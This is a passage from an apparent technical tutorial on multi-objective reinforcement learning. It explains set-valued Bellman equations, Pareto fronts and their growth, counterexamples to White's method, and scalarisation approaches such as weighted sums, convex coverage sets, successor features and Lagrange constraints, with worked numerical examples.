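1. For the final step, store one vector per state, the final reward.
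2. One step earlier, take a state and an action, and pick one stored vector for each state that could come next. Average these vectors, weighted by the transition probabilities, and add the action's reward.
3. Repeat this for every other way of picking. If the action can lead to two states, with three and four stored vectors, there are 12 ways.
4. Pool the results for all the actions and delete the dominated vectors.
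5. Do the same for every other state, then move back another step.

With a single reward, these are the ordinary Bellman equations.

Deleting dominated vectors this early loses nothing. If u dominates v at some next state, replacing v with u in any total cannot lower any entry, because probabilities are never negative.

For discounted problems, the program multiplies the next state's vectors by γ and repeats the update in sweeps. In the stay-or-leave example, with γ = 0.9 and a starting value of zero, the sets change as follows.

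| Sweep | Vectors for s | Vectors for g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (1.9, 0), (0, 1.8) | (0, 3.8) |
| 3 | (2.71, 0), (1, 1.62), (0, 3.42) | (0, 5.42) |
| 4 | (3.44, 0), (1.9, 1.46), (1, 3.08), (0, 4.88) | (0, 6.88) |

The set for s gains one vector on every sweep. Staying once and then leaving is worth (1, 16.2) in the long run, staying twice and then leaving is worth (1.9, 14.58), and so on for any number of stays. None of these values dominates another. A problem with two states and two actions can therefore have an infinite Pareto front, whereas the scalar version had one optimal value for s, 18.

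The sweeps can also keep vectors that do not belong on the front. Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020) point out in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision* that one policy may dominate another in the long run without doing so over any finite number of steps. Suppose a fast plan earns 2 for safety at the first step and nothing else, while a steady plan earns 0.2 for safety at every step and 1 for punctuality at the first. With γ = 0.9, the steady plan is worth (1, 2) in the long run, which dominates the fast plan's (0, 2). But after any finite number of sweeps the steady plan's safety total is below 2, so the program never deletes the fast plan.

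### How the sets grow

A set that gains one vector per sweep is manageable, but Mandow and colleagues describe a chain in which the set doubles in size at every step. At step t, counting from zero, the agent picks a reward of either (2ᵗ, 0) or (0, 2ᵗ). Over three steps, it divides rewards of 1, 2 and 4 between the two objectives, and each division gives a different total: (7, 0), (6, 1), (5, 2) and so on down to (0, 7). The two entries always add up to 7, so no total dominates another, and all eight are on the front.

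A chain of k steps has 2ᵏ undominated totals, which is 1,024 for 10 steps and 1,048,576 for 20. The scalar method would store one number for each state. No algorithm could shorten the list of totals, because every vector on it belongs to the front.

The rewards in this chain grow very large, which is part of the reason for the explosion. If each step instead offers (1, 0) or (0, 1), 20 steps still allow 1,048,576 policies, but their totals take only 21 different values. Mandow and colleagues prove a general bound for problems of this kind. If rewards are whole numbers within a range of width R, episodes last at most d steps, nothing is left to chance and there is no discounting, then a problem with q objectives has at most

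(R × d + 1)^(q − 1)

undominated values. The bound grows slowly with the number of steps but quickly with the number of objectives. Suppose the agent gives one point to one of ten objectives at each step. After 20 steps there are about 10 million possible totals, all undominated.

Dropping any one of the conditions can bring back exponential growth. With rewards of (1, 0) or (0, 1) and a discount factor of 0.5, each choice outweighs all the later ones combined, so all 2ᵏ sequences of choices give different totals. An undiscounted process with a 50% chance of ending after each step has the same effect.

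Mandow and colleagues measured the growth on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem. A submarine moves across a grid towards treasures on the seabed, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. In the usual version, the submarine goes where the agent steers it. In theirs, it could move only right or down, and when both moves were possible, it made the one the agent hadn't chosen 20% of the time. The table gives the number of vectors at the starting position for grids of increasing width. For the last two columns, the program rounded every vector entry during the computation.

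| Grid columns | Usual version | Random moves, exact | Rounded to 0.01 | Rounded to 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 56 | 45 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,542 | 182 | 29 |
| 6 | 6 | 34,243 | 238 | 36 |

The exact method exceeded its 96-hour limit with seven columns. Rounding to 0.02 or coarser made it possible to solve all ten columns within the limit, and rounding to 0.02 produced 491 vectors on the widest grid.

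Rounding reduced accuracy only slightly here. One way to compare sets is by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between a fixed reference point and the front. With six columns, the exact set and the set rounded to 0.01 both had a hypervolume of 252.6. The coarsest rounding gave 253.0, which is higher than the true front's hypervolume, so some of its vectors must be slightly better than any policy can achieve.

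### Thirteen vectors where there should be six

White's equations can return unattainable vectors even without rounding. White stated as a theorem that the equations give exactly the Pareto front for Markov (or memoryless) policies, which choose actions based only on the current state and the step number. Mifrani disproved this with an example that has two states and two actions.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that s₁ comes next |
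| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₁ | a₁ | (11, −5) | 3/4 |
| s₁ | a₂ | (9, 5) | 1/2 |
| s₂ | a₁ | (5, 5) | 1/2 |
| s₂ | a₂ | (5, −10) | 1/2 |

The agent starts in s₁, makes three decisions and then receives a final reward of (1, 0) in s₁ or (0, 1) in s₂. (Mifrani counts this as a horizon of four.) A deterministic memoryless policy specifies an action for each of two states at each of three decisions, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such policies. Mifrani evaluated all 64 and found six undominated totals. White's equations returned these six and seven other vectors that none of the policies attains.

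One of the seven is (30.0, −7.8). To get it, the agent takes a₁ at its first two decisions, whichever state it is in, and at the third if it is in s₂. That leaves the third decision in s₁, where a₁ is worth (11.75, −4.75) and a₂ is worth (9.5, 5.5), including the expected final reward. Neither dominates, so the program keeps both and can combine them in four ways.

| Third decision in s₁, if the agent came from s₁ | Third decision in s₁, if it came from s₂ | Expected total |
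| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | a₁ | (30.3, −9.0) |
| a₁ | a₂ | (30.0, −7.8) |
| a₂ | a₁ | (29.0, −3.3) |
| a₂ | a₂ | (28.7, −2.0) |

A memoryless policy must take the same action in s₁ whichever path led there, so it can achieve only the totals in the top and bottom rows. The equations also produce the other two because they treat the possible second states separately. Each vector stored for a second state represents a plan for the rest of the episode, and the program combines any plan for s₁ with any plan for s₂. But both second states can lead to s₁ at the third decision, where the two plans may require different actions.

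With a scalar reward, the plans never have to conflict, because the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. White assumed in the proof that one policy could always carry out the combined plans, and Mifrani identifies this assumption as the mistake.

### When the equations hold

Mifrani proves that White's equations are correct in three cases.

- **Deterministic dynamics.** If each action leads to one known state, the program has only one continuation to pick, so it has nothing to combine. When Mifrani made the example deterministic, the equations and a search through the 64 policies both gave the same four vectors. The doubling chain is also deterministic, so a memoryless policy attains every one of its 2ᵏ totals.
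- **A horizon of two or three.** Here the agent makes one or two decisions. Different paths can meet only after the last decision, when there is nothing left to disagree about.
- **Policies that remember past states.** An agent that remembers whether it came from s₁ or s₂ can follow a different plan in each case. The example has 16,384 deterministic policies of this kind, and a search through all of them found exactly the 13 vectors that the equations had returned.

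White's equations therefore always solve a well-defined problem, but that problem concerns policies with memory. The agent needs to remember only the states it has visited, not its earlier actions. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, the guide to a software package for these problems, lists White's method in the form that Mifrani corrected.

The correction also affects the interpretation of the submarine results. Different paths across the grid can lead to the same cell, and the exact method can pair each path with a different continuation from that cell. Some of the 34,243 vectors may therefore be achievable only if the submarine's moves depend on the route it took.

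### An equation for whole value functions

In November 2026, Feinstein and colleagues proved that a different set-valued equation holds for memoryless policies over an infinite discounted horizon. These policies may choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state and the step number. White's equations keep a separate set of vectors for each state, whereas their equation uses a single set, 𝕍*, of whole value functions. Each function gives a vector for every state, and all its vectors come from the same policy.

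The equation states that 𝕍* contains exactly the functions V′ of the form

V′(s) = Σₐ d(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [ C(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where V is a member of 𝕍*, C is the cost vector and d is any rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The proof rests on a simple fact. Every policy is a rule for the first step followed by a policy for the remaining steps, and any rule followed by any policy is again a policy.

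Keeping whole functions prevents the conflict in Mifrani's example, because the program can no longer take the vector for s₁ from one policy and the vector for s₂ from another. But the resulting set is much larger, since the equation has no maximum to remove bad policies. 𝕍* therefore describes every policy, and finding the Pareto front is a separate task.

A fixed point of an update is anything that the update leaves unchanged. The scalar Bellman update has exactly one, V*. The vector update has at least two, 𝕍* and the empty set. The empty set is a fixed point because the update builds new functions from old ones, so it produces none when given none.

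There can be other fixed points in between. Suppose there is one state, with two actions that have cost vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and γ is 0.9. The attainable values are (x, 10 − x) for every x from 0 to 10. This set without (0, 10) is also a fixed point, because an update produces x = 0 only from a value that already has x = 0.

Feinstein and colleagues prove that 𝕍* is the largest fixed point, meaning it contains all the others. The equation splits any function in a fixed point into the cost of one step and a discounted function from the same set, which splits in the same way. After k steps, the remaining function is multiplied by γᵏ, and this term goes to zero as k grows because the functions are bounded. The original function is therefore the value of the policy that uses the rule from each step, so it belongs to 𝕍*.

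Having several fixed points causes little trouble for repeated updates. Define the distance between two sets as the furthest that any function in either set is from the nearest function in the other. If both sets use the same rule d for the first step, discounting multiplies the gap between two paired functions by at most γ, so the distance between the sets shrinks too. Repeated updates from any nonempty bounded set therefore approach 𝕍* at the same rate as in the scalar case. Every other fixed point is either the empty set or, like the one with a missing endpoint, at distance zero from 𝕍*.

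### Memory or randomness

Feinstein and colleagues also consider a separate set for each state, as White did. Their example has two states, A and B, and two actions with costs (1, 0) and (0, 1) that don't affect where the agent goes next. With γ = 0.9, always taking the first action gives a total discounted cost of (10, 0) from either state, and always taking the second gives (0, 10). No single memoryless policy gives (10, 0) from A and (0, 10) from B, although separate policies achieve each vector.

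Even so, they show that the sets of attainable vectors at each state satisfy their own equation, in which the program may pick a vector for each next state independently. Their result differs from Mifrani's example, which seems to rule out such independent choices, because Mifrani's 64 policies are deterministic, and a policy that may act at random can often do without memory.

For example, one agent with memory achieves the vector (30.0, −7.8) by letting its third action in s₁ depend on its previous state. With probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, it is in s₁ for both its second and third decisions, and its third action is a₁. With probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 2/16, it is in s₂ for the second decision and s₁ for the third, and its third action is a₂. So when it is in s₁ for its third decision, it takes a₁ with probability 9/11. A memoryless agent that takes a₁ there with the same probability has the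 same expected total.

In general, any policy with memory can be replaced by a randomised memoryless policy that has the same expected total from a given starting state. Feinstein and colleagues take this result from 2006 work by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues.

| Permitted policies | What the equation describes | Does it hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic, memoryless | Undominated vectors at each state | Not always |
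| Deterministic, with memory of past states | Undominated vectors at each state | Yes |
| Randomised, memoryless | All attainable vectors at each state | Yes |
| Randomised, memoryless | All whole value functions | Yes |

Allowing randomised policies changes the front itself, as well as which policies reach it. The total (27.6, 0.4) is one of Mifrani's six totals, but a randomised policy can match its first entry and score 1.75 on the second, which removes it from the front. Randomness is also not always an acceptable replacement for memory. The agent that randomises and the agent that remembers have the same averages, but someone who gets only one outcome may care about more than the average.

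### Learning and acting with sets

White's equations require known rewards and transition probabilities. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, a version that learns from experience.

Ordinary Q-learning moves a stored number part of the way towards a new sample. With sets, it isn't clear which stored vector should move towards which new one. Labelling matching vectors does not solve the problem for long, because new vectors appear as the agent explores and old ones turn out to be dominated. Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid matching them at all. For each state and action, their program stores the average immediate reward R(s, a) separately from the set of undominated vectors for the next state, ND(s, a). When it needs the totals, it computes

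Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γND(s, a)

by adding the reward to each discounted vector in the set. The average reward settles down with experience, and the program simply replaces the set with the latest version. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that the method converges, since White's procedure does, but give no formal proof.

While learning, the agent still has to pick one action at a time. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried scoring each action's set of vectors by its hypervolume or by how many undominated vectors it contributes, and also tried picking at random among actions with at least one undominated vector, which needs no score. On a grid with some random moves, both scores steered the agent too strongly towards certain areas, so it stopped updating some estimates, and the random choice did slightly better. On the usual version of Deep Sea Treasure, Pareto Q-learning with the random choice was slower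 at first than training on weighted sums, but it eventually found all ten Pareto-optimal policies, while weighted sums found only the two extremes.

Choosing actions from the finished sets is harder than comparing one number per action. Suppose an agent can stop at once with (5, 5), or go on to a state that offers (10, 0) or (4, 4). Going on is reasonable if the agent then takes (10, 0). But in the new state (4, 4) is undominated too, because (5, 5) is no longer available. An agent that takes any undominated action at each step could therefore end up with (4, 4), which is worse on both objectives than stopping.

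The agent needs to choose a target vector at the start and keep pursuing it. In an undiscounted example from Van Moffaert and Nowé, three total reward vectors are achievable: (1.1, 0.5), (2.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). An agent that wants (2.2, 0.4) begins with the only available action, which earns (0.2, 0). Subtracting this leaves a target of (2.0, 0.4), and the agent next takes the action whose set contains that vector. With discounting, it would also divide the remainder by γ. The target serves as memory, because two agents in the same state may have different targets and so take different actions. The sets do not determine which target to choose at the start.

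Random transitions make it difficult to update the target. *On Following Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Roijers, Röpke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an action leads with equal probability to one of two states and earns no immediate reward. The agent can get (10, 0) or (4, 4) from the first state, and (0, 10) or (4, 4) from the second. It averages (5, 5) if it aims for (10, 0) in the first state and (0, 10) in the second. But if it keeps (5, 5) as its target and picks the closest vector, it gets (4, 4) in both.

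To find the right targets, the agent has to work out which combination of vectors for the next states averages to the current target. If there are A actions, at most P vectors per action and X possible next states, the number of combinations can reach (AP)ˣ. With two actions, 100 vectors per action and five next states, that is up to 320 billion combinations, and the agent has to do a similar search at every step. A planner could record how it built each vector, which would take extra memory. Roijers and colleagues propose training a neural network on those records to predict the next target, or searching for a good combination by trial and error.

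Other methods avoid building complete sets by returning to scalar comparisons, one trade-off at a time. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) find the front by solving a series of single-objective problems. Each stage has an upper bound on how far away any undiscovered Pareto-optimal value can be, so a user can stop when the bound is small enough. In *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia (2026) give the Bellman update a preference as an extra input. They prove that the estimates approach the front from above, and they extract a deterministic, approximately Pareto-optimal policy for each preference.

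### Which scalar guarantees survive

The table compares problems with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1.

| Guarantee with a scalar reward | With a vector reward |
| --- | --- |
| A fixed policy's values are the only solution of its Bellman equation | Kept, for each entry |
| The program can discard a worse continuation | Kept, if "worse" means dominated |
| The error bound shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep | Kept, though the sets may grow at every sweep |
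| The optimality equation has one solution | Weakened: 𝕍* is the largest of several |
| The best policy needs no memory or step count | Weakened: true from a given start if the policy may act at random |
| A deterministic policy is as good as any randomised one | Lost |
| One policy is best from every state | Lost |
| Improving one state at a time leads to an optimal policy | Lost |
| One number per state is enough | Lost |

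The error bound for White's sweeps follows from splitting a policy's value into its first k steps and the rest. After k sweeps starting from zero, some stored vector is at least as large as the first part on every objective. The rest adds at most γᵏM to any objective, where M is the largest possible total. So for every policy, the set contains a vector that falls short of the policy's value by at most γᵏM on each objective. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps still cut this bound a hundredfold. In the stay-or-leave example, the set for s would hold 44 vectors by then.

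In that example, randomness can also replace a step count. A deterministic policy has to keep track of the step to stay once and then leave, which earns (1, 16.2). A policy that stays with probability 10/19 at every step earns the same on average. Lu and colleagues prove that any weighted average of two values attainable by such stationary randomised policies is also attainable by one.

Lu and colleagues also explain why improving one state at a time fails. Their example has two states, here called x and y, and two actions, a and b. Each action leads to either state with equal probability, and the discount factor γ is 0.5.

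| State | Reward for a | Reward for b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | (1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| y | (10, 1) | (5, 2) |

An agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss in each state earns (8.25, 5.25) starting from x. Changing the probabilities in x alone raises one objective and lowers the other, and so does changing them in y alone. A search that adjusts one state at a time and accepts only improvements would stop there. But taking action a with probability 0.6 in x and always in y earns (8.9, 5.6) from x, which is better on both objectives.

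From y, the same change moves the expected values from (12.75, 3.75) to (16.3, 3.2), so the second objective gets worse. Any policy that improves on the coin tosses from x makes some objective worse from y. The coin-tossing policy is therefore Pareto-optimal if the designer compares policies at both states at once, but not if the agent always starts in x.

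## Turning several objectives into one number

A scalarisation is a formula that turns a vector of objectives into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum with fixed weights. It restores every guarantee the Bellman equation lost when values became vectors, but some Pareto-optimal trade-offs do not maximise the sum for any choice of weights. Other formulas can select those trade-offs, but they usually make the Bellman equation more complicated.

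### Weighted sums of rewards

Let w be a list of weights, one for each objective, and write w · r for the weighted sum of the entries of r. Weighting the total reward gives the same number as weighting each reward and then adding, so

w · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ w · r₀ + γ(w · r₁) + γ²(w · r₂) + … ]

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* uses this identity to show that fixed weights produce an ordinary Markov decision process with reward w · r. The optimality equation again has one solution, each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ, and some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state.

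In the stay-or-leave example, always staying is worth (10, 0) and always leaving is worth (0, 18). With weights w and 1 − w, staying scores 10w and leaving scores 18(1 − w), so the agent should leave when w is below 9/14, or about 0.643, and stay when it is above. Staying a few times and then leaving never beats both, so the weighted sum leaves only two policies from the infinite Pareto front to choose between, except at exactly 9/14, where all these policies tie.

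The example also shows why weights are hard to choose. Raising w from 0.1 to 0.6 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.64 to 0.65 replaces the whole policy. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the reward for power may not double a plant's power output. They compare two studies of a clutch controller that had to be fast and smooth. The first used a single scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several formulas and settings, and some of its policies were better than the first's.

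### Trade-offs that no weights select

The delivery robot's routes are A (10, 0), B (4, 4), C (0, 10) and D (3, 3), with punctuality first and safety second. Route B is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum ranks it first. With weights of w and 1 − w:

- A scores 10w
- C scores 10(1 − w)
- B scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or C always scores at least 5. Weights that don't add up to 1 only rescale all the scores. Optimisation researchers call a Pareto-optimal option like B "unsupported".

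*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a mine owner choosing among three sites. Two each yield a lot of a different mineral, and the third yields a smaller amount of both. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies both groups of clients, so a weighted sum of the two amounts cannot represent the owner's preferences.

If the robot may choose at random, B is no longer on the front, because a coin toss between A and C averages (5, 5). The same happens in a taxi example from *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025). Before it has to recharge, the taxi can serve three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each, for totals of (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). No weights make (1, 1) the best option, but choosing (3, 0) with probability 0.4 and (0, 2) with probability 0.6 averages (1.2, 1.2),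 which is higher than (1, 1) in both neighbourhoods.

Allowing stationary policies to randomise removes unsupported points, at least for averages. Lu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal value is then optimal for some weights. They conclude that when algorithms fail to find the whole front, weighted sums are not the cause.

However, training may not find a policy even if it is optimal for some weights. The coin toss is optimal only when the weights are equal, and then it ties with A, C and every other mixture of the two. At a weight of 0.51 on punctuality, A alone scores highest, with 5.1. Almost all weights lead to a deterministic policy, and the rest don't determine which mixture training will find.

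Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus to the reward that is larger when the policy spreads probability over several actions. Suppose the robot's bonus is minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is −1 if it always takes the same action and −0.5 if it chooses between two actions with equal probability. At a weight of 0.51, the best policy then takes A with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.45. As the weight moves from 0.4 to 0.6, the best policy passes through every mixture of A and C, and each weight has a single best policy. However, the robot no longer maximises exactly the weighted sum its owner chose. An algorithm based on this idea outperformed earlier methods on several simulated robot tasks and gave more consistent results across training runs.

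### Convex coverage sets

A designer may have to train a system before knowing the weights, as when the mine's weights are mineral prices that change daily. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every possible choice of weights. Each policy in it is optimal for some weights, and the set can leave out policies that only tie with others.

For the four routes, A and C form a convex coverage set. Such a set can contain far fewer policies than there are undominated totals. In the doubling chain, 20 steps give 1,048,576 undominated totals, but two policies are enough for all weights, because the best plan always gives every reward to the objective with the larger weight.

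The same small set also works for formulas other than weighted sums if the formula increases with every objective and applies to average returns, and the designer allows mixture policies. A mixture policy picks one of several policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Mixing A and C can produce any average return on the line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), and B lies below that line. A designer who rules out randomness needs the full Pareto front.

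An algorithm called optimistic linear support builds the set by solving one scalar problem at a time. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, explain how it chooses the weights. For the robot it would work like this:

1. Solve for punctuality alone, which gives A, and for safety alone, which gives C.
2. Find the corner weights, where the best stored policy changes. A and C tie at w = 0.5, with a score of 5.
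3. Solve the scalar problem at the corner. No route scores above 5, so the set is complete.

If there were a fifth route with scores of (7, 7), step 3 would find it. The algorithm would then check new corners at 0.3 and 0.7, find nothing better and stop after solving five scalar problems in total. It only needs to check corners because the gap between the true best score and the best stored score is largest at a corner. Between corners, the best stored score is a straight line, while the true best score is a maximum of straight lines and so can only bend upwards.

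### Learning vectors and weighting them later

A program can learn vector values instead of only scalar scores, and apply the weights when it chooses an action. This lets people examine the separate entries. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot smashed a vase. A scalar value function would show only that swerving was worth 3.451 less. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could disagree with either the estimate or the priorities.

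In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) have an agent store vectors of this kind so that it can reuse its policies when the reward changes. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the types of object the agent picks up. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of those features. Each entry satisfies the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, and the sum of the entries, weighted for a new task, gives the policy's value on that task without further training. Alegre and colleagues show that successor features are the same as the vector values of a multi-objective problem in which each feature is an objective.

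The agent scores each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score under any of them. This is called generalised policy improvement, and it can produce a policy better than any of the stored ones.

| Junction | One option | Other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | (4, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Second | (0, 4) | (3, 3) |

A policy trained only on punctuality takes (4, 0) and then (3, 3), for a total of (7, 3). One trained only on safety takes (3, 3) and then (0, 4), for a total of (3, 7). With weights of 0.5 each, both score 5. At the first junction, taking (3, 3) and then following the punctuality policy would give (6, 6), which scores 6, while taking (4, 0) scores at most 5, so the agent takes (3, 3). At the second junction it takes (3, 3) again, because that scores 3 and the alternative scores 2. Its total is (6, 6), the best possible for these weights, even though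 neither stored policy was trained on these weights.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. If the stored values are wrong by up to ε, it falls short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9. They also prove that, with exact values and feature vectors of length at most 1, the loss relative to the optimum is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has an optimal policy. When γ is 0.9 and the distance is 0.05, the loss is at most 1, while returns can reach 10.

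In one test, an agent collected objects in four rooms while the rewards changed 250 times. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which got about twice the return of plain Q-learning.

Alegre and colleagues add the stronger guarantee that the combined policy is optimal for every choice of weights if the stored policies form a convex coverage set. With such a set, picking the best stored policy for each choice of weights would also be optimal. Combining policies helps most when the set is incomplete, as at the two junctions. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure, combining three policies recovered the whole convex coverage set.

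Envelope Q-learning, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, introduced, trains one network for all weights. The network takes a state and a list of weights w as input and estimates a vector Q(s, a, w) for each action. The update is

Q(s, a, w) ← r + γE[ Q(s′, b, v) ]

where b and v are the action and the weights for which w · Q(s′, b, v) is highest. A simpler method would maximise over actions alone, using only the estimates for w. Searching over other weights as well means that if training for v has already uncovered a good plan for w, the update can use it at once.

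Choosing whole vectors broke the contraction under a lexicographic order, but it doesn't here because Yang and colleagues measure the gap between two sets of estimates by their weighted scores. When the weights are nearly equal, a tiny change can switch the robot from (10, 0) to (0, 10), but both vectors score about 5. Yang and colleagues prove that the exact update shrinks the largest gap in scores by a factor of γ, so the scores converge to the best possible for every w. The vectors themselves may not converge where policies tie.

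The guarantee holds only for weighted sums, and only when the update is computed exactly. Searching over all possible weights is infeasible, so the program has to approximate, and using a neural network adds further errors. Yang and colleagues tested the method on four problems, including a dialogue system and Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed the alternatives they tried.

### Averages and single runs

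To favour balanced results, the robot's owner could score a pair of returns by the smaller of the two. Of the four routes, B then ranks first with 4, followed by D with 3, and A and C with 0. But how B compares with the coin toss depends on when the owner takes the minimum.

| | Coin toss between A and C | Route B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum of the average returns | 5 | 4 |
| Average of each run's minimum | 0 | 4 |

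The coin toss averages 5 on both objectives, yet every single run gets 0 on one of them. If u is the formula and G is the vector of returns from one run, the two criteria are

scalarised expected return: u(E[G])

expected scalarised return: E[u(G)]

The two returns are equal for a weighted sum, so anyone who uses only weights doesn't have to choose between them. Vamplew and colleagues recommend the scalarised expected return when the average over many episodes matters, and the expected scalarised return when each episode matters. A courier firm that judges its robot on monthly averages might accept the coin toss, but a customer who will receive only one parcel would have reason to prefer B.

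The minimum is a concave formula, meaning that the score of an average is never below the average of the scores. Peng and colleagues note that, for any such formula, the expected scalarised return cannot exceed the scalarised expected return. The difference matters even with one objective. If someone values an amount x at √x, a certain 4 is worth 2, while an even chance of 0 or 10 is worth about 1.58, even though the gamble averages 5.

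The minimum is also flawed, because it scores (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally. The Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) formula avoids this. The designer picks an ideal point, such as (10, 10), and scores each option by its largest weighted shortfall from that point, so lower is better. Adding a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls breaks ties in favour of options that dominate. With weights of 0.5 and no extra term, A and C score 5, D scores 3.5 and B scores 3. Changing the weights can make any Pareto-optimal option the best, including unsupported ones.

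### Why Bellman updates fail for single runs

If the formula is a weighted sum, a program can convert each reward into a number as it arrives. Other formulas can give the wrong answer when applied to each reward separately. For example, suppose the formula takes the minimum, and the rewards are (0, 3) and then (3, 0). Each has a minimum of 0, so the converted rewards add up to 0, but the total reward is (3, 3), which has a minimum of 3.

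Applying the formula only at the end creates a different problem. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which the agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4), with equal probability. Either way, it reaches the same state, where it chooses between a further (4, 0) and a further (0, 4). The score is the smaller of the two totals for that run.

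An agent that remembers the first payment takes the opposite one, so its total is always (4, 4) and its expected minimum is 4. An agent that sees only the current state picks the opposite payment half the time, whatever policy it follows, including a random one. The other half of the time it ends up with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so its expected minimum is 2.

An ordinary Bellman update stores one best value for the second state, but here the best action in that state depends on the past. Peng and colleagues give a case where considering only future rewards leads to the wrong choice. Suppose the score is the geometric mean of the two totals, and the agent can earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0) from now on. Based on future rewards alone, (1, 1) is better. But if the agent has already earned (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) or (10, 10), and (10, 10) scores far higher.

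If the objective is the scalarised expected return, the memoryless agent in Vamplew and Foale's example could choose by tossing a coin. Its average total would be (4, 4), so the minimum would be 4, the same as it would get with memory.

### Adding past rewards to the state

The standard repair is to include the rewards so far in the state. Let c be the discounted total the agent has already received, t the number of steps left, and T the number of steps in the whole episode. Peng and colleagues derive the equation

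V(s, c, t) = max over a of E[ V(s′, c + γᵀ⁻ᵗr, t − 1) ]

with V(s, c, 0) = u(c). The program applies the formula u once, when no steps remain. All the values are then single numbers, so the maximum is an ordinary one. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the second state splits into one with c = (4, 0) and one with c = (0, 4). The best action in each leads to a total of (4, 4), so both are worth 4, and so is the start.

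The computation grows with the number of possible values of c. In the doubling chain, every sequence of choices gives a different value. Peng and colleagues limit the number by rounding each entry of c down to a multiple of α, which leaves roughly (T/α)ᵈ possible values for d objectives if no reward exceeds 1. With 100 steps and α = 1, each combination of state and steps left has about 10,000 possible values of c for two objectives and 10 billion for five.

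They prove that if small changes in the totals cause only small changes in the score, a fine enough grid gives a policy as close to optimal as the designer wants. The running time grows polynomially with the number of states and steps, but exponentially with the number of objectives. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action, although the next state may be random.

In the main test, a taxi had to divide 100 steps among several queues of passengers, one for each objective. The geometric mean and the minimum both reward balance across objectives, and higher scores are better.

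| Formula | Queues | Rounded totals in the state | Equal weights | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 7.56 | 0 | 6.41 |
| Geometric mean | 5 | 2.31 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Minimum | 2 | 3.00 | 0 | 4.07 |
| Minimum | 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.03 |
| Minimum | 5 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum scored zero throughout, which on either formula means that some queue got nothing. The new method did best in most settings, but with two queues and the minimum as the formula, it scored lower than a method that follows the best policy for each queue in turn. An exactly optimal policy could not have scored lower on the same problem. The new method may have done so because Peng and colleagues used a coarser grid than their theorem requires.

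Vamplew and Foale point out another drawback, which arises after training. An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once its policy is fixed, but an agent whose state includes c still needs them to determine its current state. Rewards are easy to supply in a video game. However, some robots learn household tasks using thermal cameras and motion sensors to measure the reward, and owners may not want to install that equipment in their homes.

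A model that predicts the rewards can replace the sensors, but the agent has to be trained with that model. Vamplew and Foale extend their example with a second opening action, which always leads to a total of (3, 3). With real rewards, the agent should choose the original gamble and then balance the payments, for a score of 4. A reward model predicts the average first payment, (2, 2), so the agent can't tell which payment it received. An agent that trained on real rewards and then switched to the model would still gamble and would score 2 on average. An agent that trained with the model from the start would learn to choose the second action, for a guaranteed score of 3.

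The agent does not need c when the current state determines it, as in some problems where nothing is random, or when all the rewards come at the end. Even then, some learning algorithms use c to choose actions.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

Designers often find it easier to set a minimum level than a weight. Suppose the robot's owner wants as much punctuality as possible, provided that safety averages at least 4. The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which puts a price on safety, and gives each policy the score

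punctuality + λ × (safety − 4)

For any fixed λ this is a weighted sum minus a constant, so all the usual Bellman guarantees apply. Training alternates between finding the best policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. The price rises when safety is below 4 and falls when it is above, but never goes below zero:

λ(new) = max(0, λ(old) + η(4 − safety))

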